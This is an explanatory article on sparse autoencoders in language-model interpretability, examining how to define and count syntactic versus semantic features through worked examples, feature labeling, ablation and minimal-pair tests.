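# How Many of a Language Model's Features Are Syntactic

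## Language models, sparse autoencoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into thousands or millions of features, and in the best-known cases a feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers use SAEs to find out what a model represents, and in AI safety work they look for features connected with deception, bias or dangerous knowledge. Many features respond to something plainer, such as a plural noun, a full stop or the word "The" at the start of a sentence. There is no agreed figure for how many features are syntactic, meaning that they fire according to grammatical form and fire the same way when the content words change.

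### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and predicts the next one. It begins by looking up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that recurs throughout research on SAEs, each vector holds 2,304 numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

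$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l) + \text{FFN}\big(x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l)\big)$$

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block (FFN) processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector at each position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

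A language model is trained only to give a high probability to the token that actually came next, but it needs grammar to do this well. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb "are" is more likely than "is", because the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied this kind of agreement in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They trained a small recurrent network, an older design than today's models, to predict from the preceding words whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural, and tested it on about 1.2 million cases from Wikipedia. It was wrong in 0.83% of them. Versions that saw only the nouns were wrong in 4 to 5%, so a crude cue is usually enough in ordinary text, where the subject is often right beside its verb. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject,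 the noun-only versions were wrong 40 to 46% of the time and the full network about 6%.

That network was trained explicitly on verb number. A second network, trained only to predict the next word, did worse than chance on the hard cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was too weak a signal to teach this kind of dependency. Results from later models overturned that conclusion. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) found that language models consistently give grammatical tokens higher probability than ungrammatical ones, although their accuracy on long-distance agreement still varies with the particular nouns and verbs.

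So by the last layer the vector at "cabinet" has to favour "are", and by then the model has to have added the information that the subject is plural. That information is as much a part of the model's activity as any concept, so a tool that breaks the activity into its parts should find it. A grammatical feature is therefore not in itself a sign that the tool has failed.

### The equations, with one token followed through

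Reading the residual stream number by number does not get far. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, though not exactly, at right angles. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with the following equations. For a residual-stream vector $x$ and features numbered $i = 1, \dots, F$, the encoder computes

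$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $w_i^{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads and $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ the direction it writes. The terms $b$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The full set of $F$ features is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises the loss

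$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \|w_i^{\text{dec}}\|\Big]$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises activation with weight $\lambda$ and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. The factor $\|w_i^{\text{dec}}\|$ is the length of the direction that feature $i$ writes. Without it, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match. A common alternative, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, drops the sparsity term and keeps only the $K$ largest activations for each token.

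In an invented example, a model has three numbers per token and a dictionary of four features. After "The keys", the vector at "keys" is (2.0, 1.1, 0.2). Each feature's encoder and decoder use the same direction, every direction has length 1, and every encoder offset is −0.5.

| Feature (invented) | Direction | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
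| Locks and doors | (0, 1, 0) | 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "The" at the start of a sentence | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| Legal language | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.2 + 0.16 − 0.5 = −1.54 | 0 |

Two features fire. With a decoder offset of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), the reconstruction is (1.9, 1.0, 0.1), which misses the true vector by 0.1 in each place, for a squared error of 0.03. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the sparsity term comes to 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.6) = 0.21 and the loss for this token to 0.24. One of the two active features is grammatical and the other is about meaning, and nothing in the loss prefers either kind as such. (A single entry for the word "keys", pointing along the sum of the two active directions, would give the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 0.16, an early hint of why training may favour shallow features.)

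Real dictionaries are far larger. The three that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. The percentage of features that are syntactic therefore depends on whether the total includes those that never fired. Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary fired, so dividing a count of syntactic features by that number would give nearly three times the percentage obtained by dividing the same count by all 34 million.

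A percentage also describes the features from only one training run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reviews Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction. This makes the problem less serious but doesn't remove it, because a count of features gives the unstable ones the same weight as the rest.

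### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces directions and activations, but no description of what each feature responds to. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". With millions of features to describe, researchers usually use another language model. In the standard procedure, they run a large body of text through the original model, record how strongly the feature fires on each token, and collect the passages with the highest activations. A second model reads those passages and writes a short description of what they share. To score the description, researchers can have a model mark which further texts have the described property, then check how well the marks agree with the feature's real activations.

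Labeling a feature from its strongest examples biases the result, because the label can be too narrow for weaker activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activates most strongly on references to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues also saw it activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They found that features generally become less specific as activation falls.

A label made this way describes when a feature fires, but not what the feature does to the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it raises the probability of words to do with war. Together, these findings suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest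 alone. For 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared by hand the usual label (the input label) with one written from the tokens that the feature promotes (the output label). The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13% they had no clear relation. All 100 comparisons used descriptions that had passed tests on both the input and the output side, so poor labels do not explain the mismatch.

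A feature's label can mislead even when it fits both the text that activates the feature and the tokens the feature promotes. The May instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, from a close relative of the SAE, that both fire on the word "green" and both appear to promote green-related tokens. When the model was asked "What is the color of grass?", suppressing one feature changed its answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be involved in producing numerical colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature switched the answer to the code for blue. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary, but the same caution applies to grammatical labels, since a feature labelled "plural nouns" may or may not help the model choose "are".

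### Ablation, steering and probes

Ablation is the most direct check on what a feature does. A researcher sets the feature's activation to zero (or to an average value) and sees how the model's output changes. In the invented example, ablating "plural noun" subtracts 1.5 from the first number, changing the vector from (2.0, 1.1, 0.2) to (0.5, 1.1, 0.2). If the model then stops preferring "are", the feature contributed to that preference. The edit needs to start from the original vector. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that starting from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction mixes the effect of the edit with damage from the reconstruction error. They also warn that ablating a feature the model uses may change nothing if the model has several ways to reach the same answer.

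Steering strengthens or weakens a feature while the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can change the model's behaviour when it is unnaturally strong, but not what it contributes at its normal strength.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a model's activations without needing a dictionary. The training examples are labelled for the property of interest, such as whether a text expresses happiness. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the labelled groups. However, the model may not use that information, and the information may not be the concept the researcher had in mind. The researcher must also choose the concept in advance,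 whereas an SAE learns its features without being given any concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Two large evaluations in 2025 found that SAEs performed worse than simpler techniques at detecting a given concept or steering a model towards one, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on them. Peng and colleagues reply that those tests all start from a known concept, and that SAEs are useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to name. Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion in their survey of 138 studies up to October 2026. They recommend using a well-tuned probe to detect a known concept, and trying directions taken straight from the activations before using an SAE to control output. In one benchmark for controlling the language a model answers in, such directions scored 84.5 against 42.3 for SAE features, though the two methods used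 different layers. SAEs look better when a reusable set of fine-grained features helps with discovery or with answering many questions at once. They also distinguish four claims that are often confused and need separate evidence: that an SAE has recovered the right structure, that a feature's description is accurate, that the model itself computes with the feature, and that the feature is useful for some task. Only eight of the 138 studies are mainly about linguistic structure, or 15 if secondary topics count.

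### Concepts and grammar in one dictionary

If SAEs are mainly useful for discovering unknown concepts, the mix of features in the dictionary matters a good deal, because a researcher has to search through whatever features it contains instead of going straight to the one that matches a known concept. The famous examples are a poor guide to this mix. Templeton and colleagues picked theirs for being interesting or easy to interpret, and they state that the simple features they examined closely are not a representative sample.

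Researchers who work with whole dictionaries describe the features less favourably. The June instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs valuable for studying safety-related behaviour but describes many features as "boring" because they follow syntax or the specific tokens a model uses to express a decision. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many features in one widely used set for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, mostly track simple statistics of the input. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, go further, arguing that existing SAEs mostly recover syntactic information. Their recurring example is a feature of Gemma-2-2B labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences".

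None of these three works supports "many" or "mostly" with a count, and neither word specifies a share. Bhalla and colleagues also use "syntactic" for quite different features, including those for plural nouns, capitalised first words and full stops. A feature for plural nouns has to group thousands of different words by their grammar, while a feature for full stops could work by recognising one token. The share of syntactic features therefore depends on whether both kinds are counted as syntactic.

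## What counts as a syntactic feature

Editing a text can show whether a plural-noun feature and a full-stop feature belong in the same category. A plural-noun feature should still fire if "treaties" replaces "keys", because the grammar is the same. But if a question mark replaces the full stop, a full-stop feature should stop firing, even though the sentence still ends there.

### Six things a feature can follow

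Edits of this sort separate six things that might explain when a feature fires.

| The feature follows | Example | It should keep firing when | It should stop firing when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | "color" | the rest of the text changes | "color" becomes "colors" |
| A word in all its forms | "color", "colors", "coloring" | only the ending changes | "color" becomes "shade" |
| A part of speech | nouns | "dog" becomes "treaty" | "a walk" becomes "to walk" |
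| A construction | the passive, as in "the dog was fed" | the text becomes "the treaty was signed" | the text becomes "someone fed the dog" |
| A position in the text | the first few tokens of a sentence | other words fill those places | the same words come later in the sentence |
| A meaning or topic | pets, as in "the dog was fed" | the text becomes "someone gave the puppy its dinner" | the text becomes "the treaty was signed" |

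In the strict sense, a feature is syntactic if it responds to grammatical form regardless of the content words. Only features for parts of speech and constructions meet this definition. A feature that activates on "the" but not on "a" or "every" is tracking a token, even though "the" is a grammatical word. A feature can be syntactic whether it depends on nearby or distant text, since a verb can agree with a subject many words earlier.

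Researchers define these categories differently. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed thousands of features by hand and built a small formal language for describing them. The language has components for an exact string, a word in all its forms and a conceptual field such as colours. It can also restrict a match to a context, so that a description covers "Green Party" but not "green apple". It has no component for a part of speech, so a description of a plural-noun feature would probably have to treat "plural noun" as a conceptual field. In descriptions of 1,000 features per layer from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the word-level component became rarer in later layers and conceptual fields became more common. Some of those fields may be grammatical, so this trend is not clear evidence of a shift from wording to meaning.

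Real features also fit the textbook categories loosely. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features of Gemma-2-2B, meaning those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Single parts of speech were mostly poor predictors of when these features fired. A broader class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better, scoring about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the view in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) that a part of speech combines several kinds of cue, including word endings and typical neighbouring words, and need not correspond to a single feature.

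Sun and colleagues also compared each dense feature with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, and found some that track position. Adding artificial line breaks did not disturb the paragraph features, which suggests that they track where a paragraph really begins rather than simply counting from the last line break.

The word "semantic" has no settled definition either. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a strict test in which a language model reads ten strong activations of a feature. The feature passes only if one coherent concept best explains at least six, and no surface rule is enough to explain them. Surface rules include exact tokens, punctuation and local syntax, so the test excludes features for grammar and spelling without distinguishing between the two. Named entities also count as surface rules, so a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge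 could fail.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use "semantic" in almost the opposite sense. They call a feature semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and close together in the model's representation, and if its effect falls on few tokens. Their example of a suitable cluster is "http", "HTTP" and "https". A feature that fired on that cluster and promoted it would be semantic by their criterion but superficial by the other one.

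Even with agreed categories, a feature's strongest examples may not be enough to place it. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which compares language models with brain scans, used GPT-4 to put each feature into exactly one of five categories: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other. One feature of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, fires on "believed", "wanted", "thought", "decided" and "agreed", and the human judgement was that it clearly represents mental states. But all five words are past-tense verbs that come straight after a pronoun. To rule out the grammatical reading, someone would have to check that the feature stays off for "she walked" and fires for "her belief". The case for a semantic reading is stronger for a feature that fires on "sad", "furious", "joy" and "dread", because two of those are adjectives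 and two are nouns.

Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed well on which features were syntactic, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.83. This shows that they read the examples in the same way, but not that their reading was correct.

### Recognising the input and pushing the next token

Calling a feature "syntactic prediction machinery" makes two claims at once: that the feature has to do with grammatical form, and that it pushes the model towards particular next tokens. Either can be true without the other. A feature reads one direction and writes another, and Liu and Deng compare each of these directly with the model's vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling, the two scores for feature $i$ and token $t$ are

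$$\text{recognise}_i(t) = e_t \cdot w_i^{\text{enc}} \qquad\qquad \text{push}_i(t) = u_t \cdot w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

where $e_t$ is the vector that the model looks up when it reads token $t$, and $u_t$ is the vector that it uses to score $t$ as a possible next token. A high first score means that reading the token tends to switch the feature on. A high second score means that the feature, once on, makes the token more likely to come next.

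The tokens that activate a feature can differ from those it promotes in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two examples in Gemma-2. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" but has almost no useful effect on the output. Amplifying it heavily made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", but the tokens that activate it most are not forms of "hair". Amplifying it by a suitable amount produced fluent text in which a girl's hair was "a mess".

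Of the 100 features scored per layer in two sizes of Gemma-2, few scored high for both recognising and pushing. Recognition dominated in the first half of the layers and pushing in the last third, while features in between scored low on both. Features with low scores can still affect the model's computation, because, as Liu and Deng point out, a feature can change where the next attention layer attends without lining up with any recognisable token.

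Combining the two questions gives four cells. The example of grammatical pushing comes from *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026). Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and found separate features for marking a plural noun and for producing a plural verb.

| | Recognises something in the input | Pushes the next token |
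|---|---|---|
| **Grammatical form** | Fires on "who", "that", "which" and "where" when they open a relative clause (Guo and colleagues) | Favours "are", "do" and "have" over "is", "does" and "has" (Solinsky and Pakhomov) |
| **Meaning** | Fires on "sad", "joy", "dread" and "furious" (Guo and colleagues) | Promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" (Liu and Deng) |

Only the plural-verb feature is syntactic prediction machinery in the strict sense. The feature for relative clauses is syntactic, but its place in the table does not show how it affects the output. The feature for cold things helps predict the next token but is unrelated to grammar.

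Some features fit none of the cells. In layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that raise or lower the scores of tokens beginning with a particular letter, such as R or M. These features act on the next token and ignore meaning, but they depend on spelling rather than grammar. The "primary" and "hair" features are also hard to place because each is tied to a single word, and until someone tests synonyms, it is unclear whether the word or its meaning matters.

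The five categories that Guo and colleagues used mix the two questions. They treat "prediction" as an alternative to "semantic" and "syntactic", although a feature could easily be both semantic and predictive. Guo and colleagues assigned a feature to "prediction" if its activation correlated above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. For the same set of features in one layer, the semantic share was 37% with a threshold of 0.3, 41% with 0.5, and 44% with 0.7.

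### Plurals, commands and hedges

A noun like "keys" is plural in both grammar and meaning, since it takes the verb "are" and refers to more than one key. Grammar and meaning can differ in words like "scissors", which takes a plural verb even for a single object, and "furniture", which takes a singular verb even for a roomful of objects. A feature that tracks grammatical plurality should fire on "scissors", and one that tracks quantity should fire on "furniture".

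The plural features in Pythia-70M raise a further problem because they also divide by topic. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one that fires most on words for people ("men", "children" and many occupations), another on words for objects ("balloons", "lamps", "cameras"), and a third on words related to art, learning and religion ("songs", "scholars", "saints"). All three helped the model choose a plural verb. They serve a grammatical function, but changing the content words changes how they fire, so they don't meet the strict definition of a syntactic feature. A dictionary with one general plural feature in their place could hold much the same grammatical information, but it would have one more strictly syntactic feature.

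A sentence's grammatical form can differ from what the speaker is using it to do. "Close the door" is imperative in form and makes a request. "Could you close the door?" makes the same request as a question, and "Have a nice day" is imperative but doesn't really order anyone to do anything. A feature for the imperative should fire on the first and third sentences, and a feature for requests on the first two. A researcher who tests only sentences like "Close the door" can't tell which of the two features they have found.

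Some linguists would object to separating form from function. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) explains that constructionist theories of grammar treat all linguistic knowledge as a network of pairings between a form and a function. On that view, the typical use of the imperative is part of the construction. The test still works because it only checks whether a feature follows the form or the function when a sentence has one without the other.

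A feature that fires on hedging words such as "may", "might" and "perhaps" could represent uncertainty, or it could just respond to a few tokens that often express it. "You may leave now" helps distinguish the two, since it contains "may" but gives permission. So does "The evidence is thin", which expresses doubt without a hedging word. A purely grammatical feature for modal verbs would fire on both "may" and "must" and ignore "perhaps". Guo and colleagues list a real feature with a similar ambiguity as borderline. It fires on "never", "suddenly", "rarely", "surprisingly" and "unexpectedly", which are all adverbs and nearly all about something unusual.

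### A word bound to a role

A feature for "actor as the subject of the sentence" depends on both a word and its grammatical role. It should switch off when "chef" replaces "actor", so it isn't strictly syntactic, but it should also switch off when the actor becomes the object, so it isn't simply a feature for actors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, August 2026) gives a mathematical account of why a model might have such features.

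They start from the problem of storing a whole sentence in one vector. If the model simply added a vector for each word, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would come out identical. Their hypothesis is that the model binds each word, which they call a filler, to a role such as subject or object. With $f$ for filler vectors and $r$ for role vectors, the sentence becomes

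$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

before a final linear map turns it into the model's own vector. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, let "actor" be (1, 0), "chef" (0, 1), "subject" (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$T_{\text{actor sees chef}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{chef sees actor}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

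The first column of each table of numbers gives the subject and the second gives the object. To read off a role in general, one multiplies $T$ by a vector $u$ that picks out that role and cancels the others. An SAE feature for "actor as subject" can then compute

$$f_{\text{actor}} \cdot (T\, u_{\text{subject}})$$

which measures how closely the word in the subject role matches "actor". It comes to 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second.

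Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the formula to vectors from three embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for tasks such as search, and three language models, where they used the vector at the final full stop. The formula captured over 90% of the variance in the embedding models and over 60% in the language models. They then used the fitted formula to build SAEs with one feature for each pair of word and role. These SAEs reconstructed the vectors nearly as well as SAEs trained in the usual way, capturing 96% of the variance on average.

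The researchers also checked whether the features tracked the intended pairs by measuring how often a feature was more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the constructed features scored 94.9% and those of an ordinary SAE scored 94.1%. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because if the comparison sentences are drawn at random, "actor" is the object in only about one in 77 of them, so a feature that fired on "actor" in either role would score around 99%. Probes provide better evidence for the roles, since they recovered the subject and the object separately with high accuracy. All the sentences followed one simple pattern, and the researchers specified the roles by hand, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary text.

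If dictionaries do contain word-and-role features, they complicate any count. For the 77 nouns and two roles in this experiment, a dictionary with one feature per pair needs 154 features, none of them strictly syntactic. A dictionary with separate word and role features needs 79, of which only the two role features, or 2.5%, are syntactic. Word-and-role features are most useful at the full stop, where separate features for two words and two roles would not record who saw whom. At the token "actor" itself, a word feature and a role feature can fire together without ambiguity.

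### Shares of entries, of firings and of effect

Suppose that everyone agrees on which features are syntactic. There are still three quite different percentages to report. Let $S$ be the set of syntactic features in a dictionary of $F$, let $p_i$ be the fraction of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, and let $d_i$ be the average effect of one firing on the model's predictions, measured by ablation. The shares are

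$$\text{entries} = \frac{|S|}{F} \qquad \text{firings} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} p_i}{\sum_{i} p_i} \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} p_i d_i}{\sum_{i} p_i d_i}$$

In a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 features, 500 are syntactic. Each syntactic feature fires on 4% of tokens, and each of the others fires on 0.2%. An average token then has 500 × 0.04 = 20 active syntactic features and 9,500 × 0.002 = 19 others. Syntactic features are 5% of the dictionary but about 51% of the firings.

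The share of effect depends on how much each firing matters. If one firing of a non-syntactic feature changes the prediction three times as much as one firing of a syntactic feature, the syntactic share of effect is 20 / (20 + 57), or 26%. If syntactic firings matter three times as much, the share is 60 / (60 + 19), or 76%. (Both figures assume that effects add up, which they often don't when features back each other up.)

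Real dictionaries have gaps of this kind. Sun and colleagues found 114 letter features in layer 25. Of these, 21 were dense, and they made up a fifth of all the dense features in that layer. That implies about 105 dense features, enough for more than ten to be active on the average token. The semantic share can also rise when the measure changes. In the middle of GPT-2 XL, the features that Guo and colleagues classed as semantic were 41% of the entries but accounted for 52% of the variance in activation, which depends on how strongly features fire as well as how often.

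Features also vary in how much they affect the output. Arad and colleagues amplified features of Gemma-2 one at a time and scored each on its effect on the tokens it was supposed to promote. About 60% scored below 0.01, while the "hair" feature scored 0.81.

The right share to use depends on the task. The share of entries matters to someone browsing a dictionary for a concept. The share of firings matters to an auditor who looks at every feature active in a transcript. In the hypothetical dictionary, about half of the firings they read would come from grammatical features. Only the share of effect can support a claim about what the model mostly computes.

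### The argument from the training objective

Next-token prediction is the main objective of the first and longest stage of a language model's training, although chat models go through further stages with other goals. People often conclude from this that a model's features must be mostly syntactic, without counting them.

The argument then holds only if prediction is mostly a matter of grammar. One of the prompts that Zhang and McCoy used gives a reason to doubt this. After "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the grammatical continuations are a noun or something that leads up to one. The model can also use grammar to predict that "by" introduces whoever does the seeing. But any of the 77 occupations would be grammatical, and choosing among 77 equally likely words takes about 6.3 bits of information, which the model can get only from the earlier sentence.

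The researchers confirmed that this content reaches the point of prediction. They copied single activations from this prompt into a matching prompt about an actor and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". Copying worked at the subject noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers. So just before the model answers, the vector it predicts from encodes the identity of a particular person. Other continuations depend on a topic or a fact, such as the name of a capital city. Grammar does help a lot to predict the many commas, articles and prepositions in ordinary text, and one could fairly argue that it contributes most to predicting most tokens. That claim is about grammar's share of the effect, which would have to be measured.

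Liu and Deng point out that an SAE is trained for reconstruction, not prediction. Its dictionary therefore contains features for whatever is large in the activations, whether or not it helps the model. For example, Sun and colleagues describe a part of the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B that is large but has little direct influence on which token comes next. Only 0.4% of the features in layer 25 line up with it, yet they account for 40% of the dense features there. Some of these features seem to regulate how confident the model is, which is neither syntax nor meaning.

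Finally, the argument requires most dictionary entries to be syntactic, and grammar's importance to the model does not establish that. English has a limited number of grammatical distinctions and an enormous number of topics, names and facts. A model could rely on grammar at every token and still need only a few hundred features for it, each firing constantly, as in the hypothetical dictionary. Alternatively, the SAE could divide each distinction by topic, as happened with the plural nouns of Pythia-70M, and fill thousands of entries with the same grammar. Training the model to predict tokens is compatible with both outcomes.

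## Testing features with minimal pairs and controlled sentences

Measuring how much of a dictionary is syntactic requires a test that works on one feature at a time. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use a suitable method: they write sentences that differ in only one grammatical property, record how readers respond to each version, and attribute any consistent difference in the responses to that property.

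### Sentences that differ in one property

"When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle" is hard to read because most people first think the dog scratched the vet, then have to start again when they reach "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents the mistake. But if people read "took off" more slowly without the comma, the missing comma itself may be what slows them down, so experimenters add a second pair of sentences with "struggled" in place of "scratched". "Struggled" can't take an object, so a reader who uses that fact needs the comma less. The evidence for grammatical knowledge is that the comma helps more after "scratched" than after "struggled".

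Language models have no reading times, so Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, used surprisal instead. The surprisal of a word is

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. They ran 32 sets of four sentences like these through four models. In all four, the surprisal of "took off" was higher without the comma. Only the two networks trained on large amounts of text showed a significantly smaller comma effect after "struggled". With the "scratched" pair alone, all four models would have passed.

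The versions must also match in meaning. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal reason. They write the probability of a string $s$ as a sum over the messages $m$ it might express and over whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically ($g = 1$) or made an error ($g = 0$):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

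A grammatical sentence can be improbable just because few people want to say it. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people rarely write about several moons. Comparing "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge" avoids this problem because both are about one moon. Tests of features should also use matched sentences, because a feature that separates "The moons emerge" from "The moon emerge" may be responding to the number of moons rather than to grammaticality.

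Even with a well-matched pair, a model can sometimes use meaning instead of syntax to choose the verb. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", it could choose the plural verb because dogs bark and parks don't, as *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed such clues by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the last verb still has to be singular. A recurrent network trained only to predict the next word chose the right English verb form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. A simpler model that relied on five-word sequences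 fell from 63.4% to 43.4%. The English test had only 41 original sentences, but the network also did well in Italian, Hebrew and Russian. This was one of the results that overturned the pessimistic conclusion Linzen and colleagues drew in 2016 from their agreement tests.

Later collections covered much more than agreement. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) used templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, including "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in 81.5% of pairs, while individual people chose it in 88.6%. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) assembled the 34 test suites that make up the online platform SyntaxGym. Most use four versions of each sentence, as in the dog and vet example, and a model must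 satisfy every predicted inequality to pass an item. Random guessing succeeds about 25% of the time.

Minimal pairs are now a standard test format. A descendant of BLiMP covers subject-verb agreement in 101 languages, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses agreement only as a control because current models already handle it well. Two recent benchmarks show that word choice can still affect the results. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words such as "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation. Across 14 models, the best predictor of success was how well simple statistics of short word sequences could solve the same pairs. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaces common content words with rare ones. Scores on yes/no questions about grammaticality fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 on the items that at least two human annotators supported. A feature that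 seems to respond to a construction could likewise be responding to a familiar word sequence, or could fail to respond when the words are unusual.

### From the model's output to a single feature

A feature has an activation on every token, so activation can replace surprisal in any of these designs. But in models like GPT-2, which read from left to right, comparing activations between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence can only find features that respond at or after the error. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" are identical up to the verb, so every feature has the same activation on "The cats" in both. The comparison therefore misses a feature that marks "cats" as plural, even though that feature may do the most to make "annoy" likely.

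Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used the BLiMP pairs and the SAEs of six models to search for features that detect grammatical errors. They ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on ungrammatical sentences, then ablated the top ones together. If these features detect errors, ablating them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical sentences more than the grammatical ones. They compared the results with ablations of random features.

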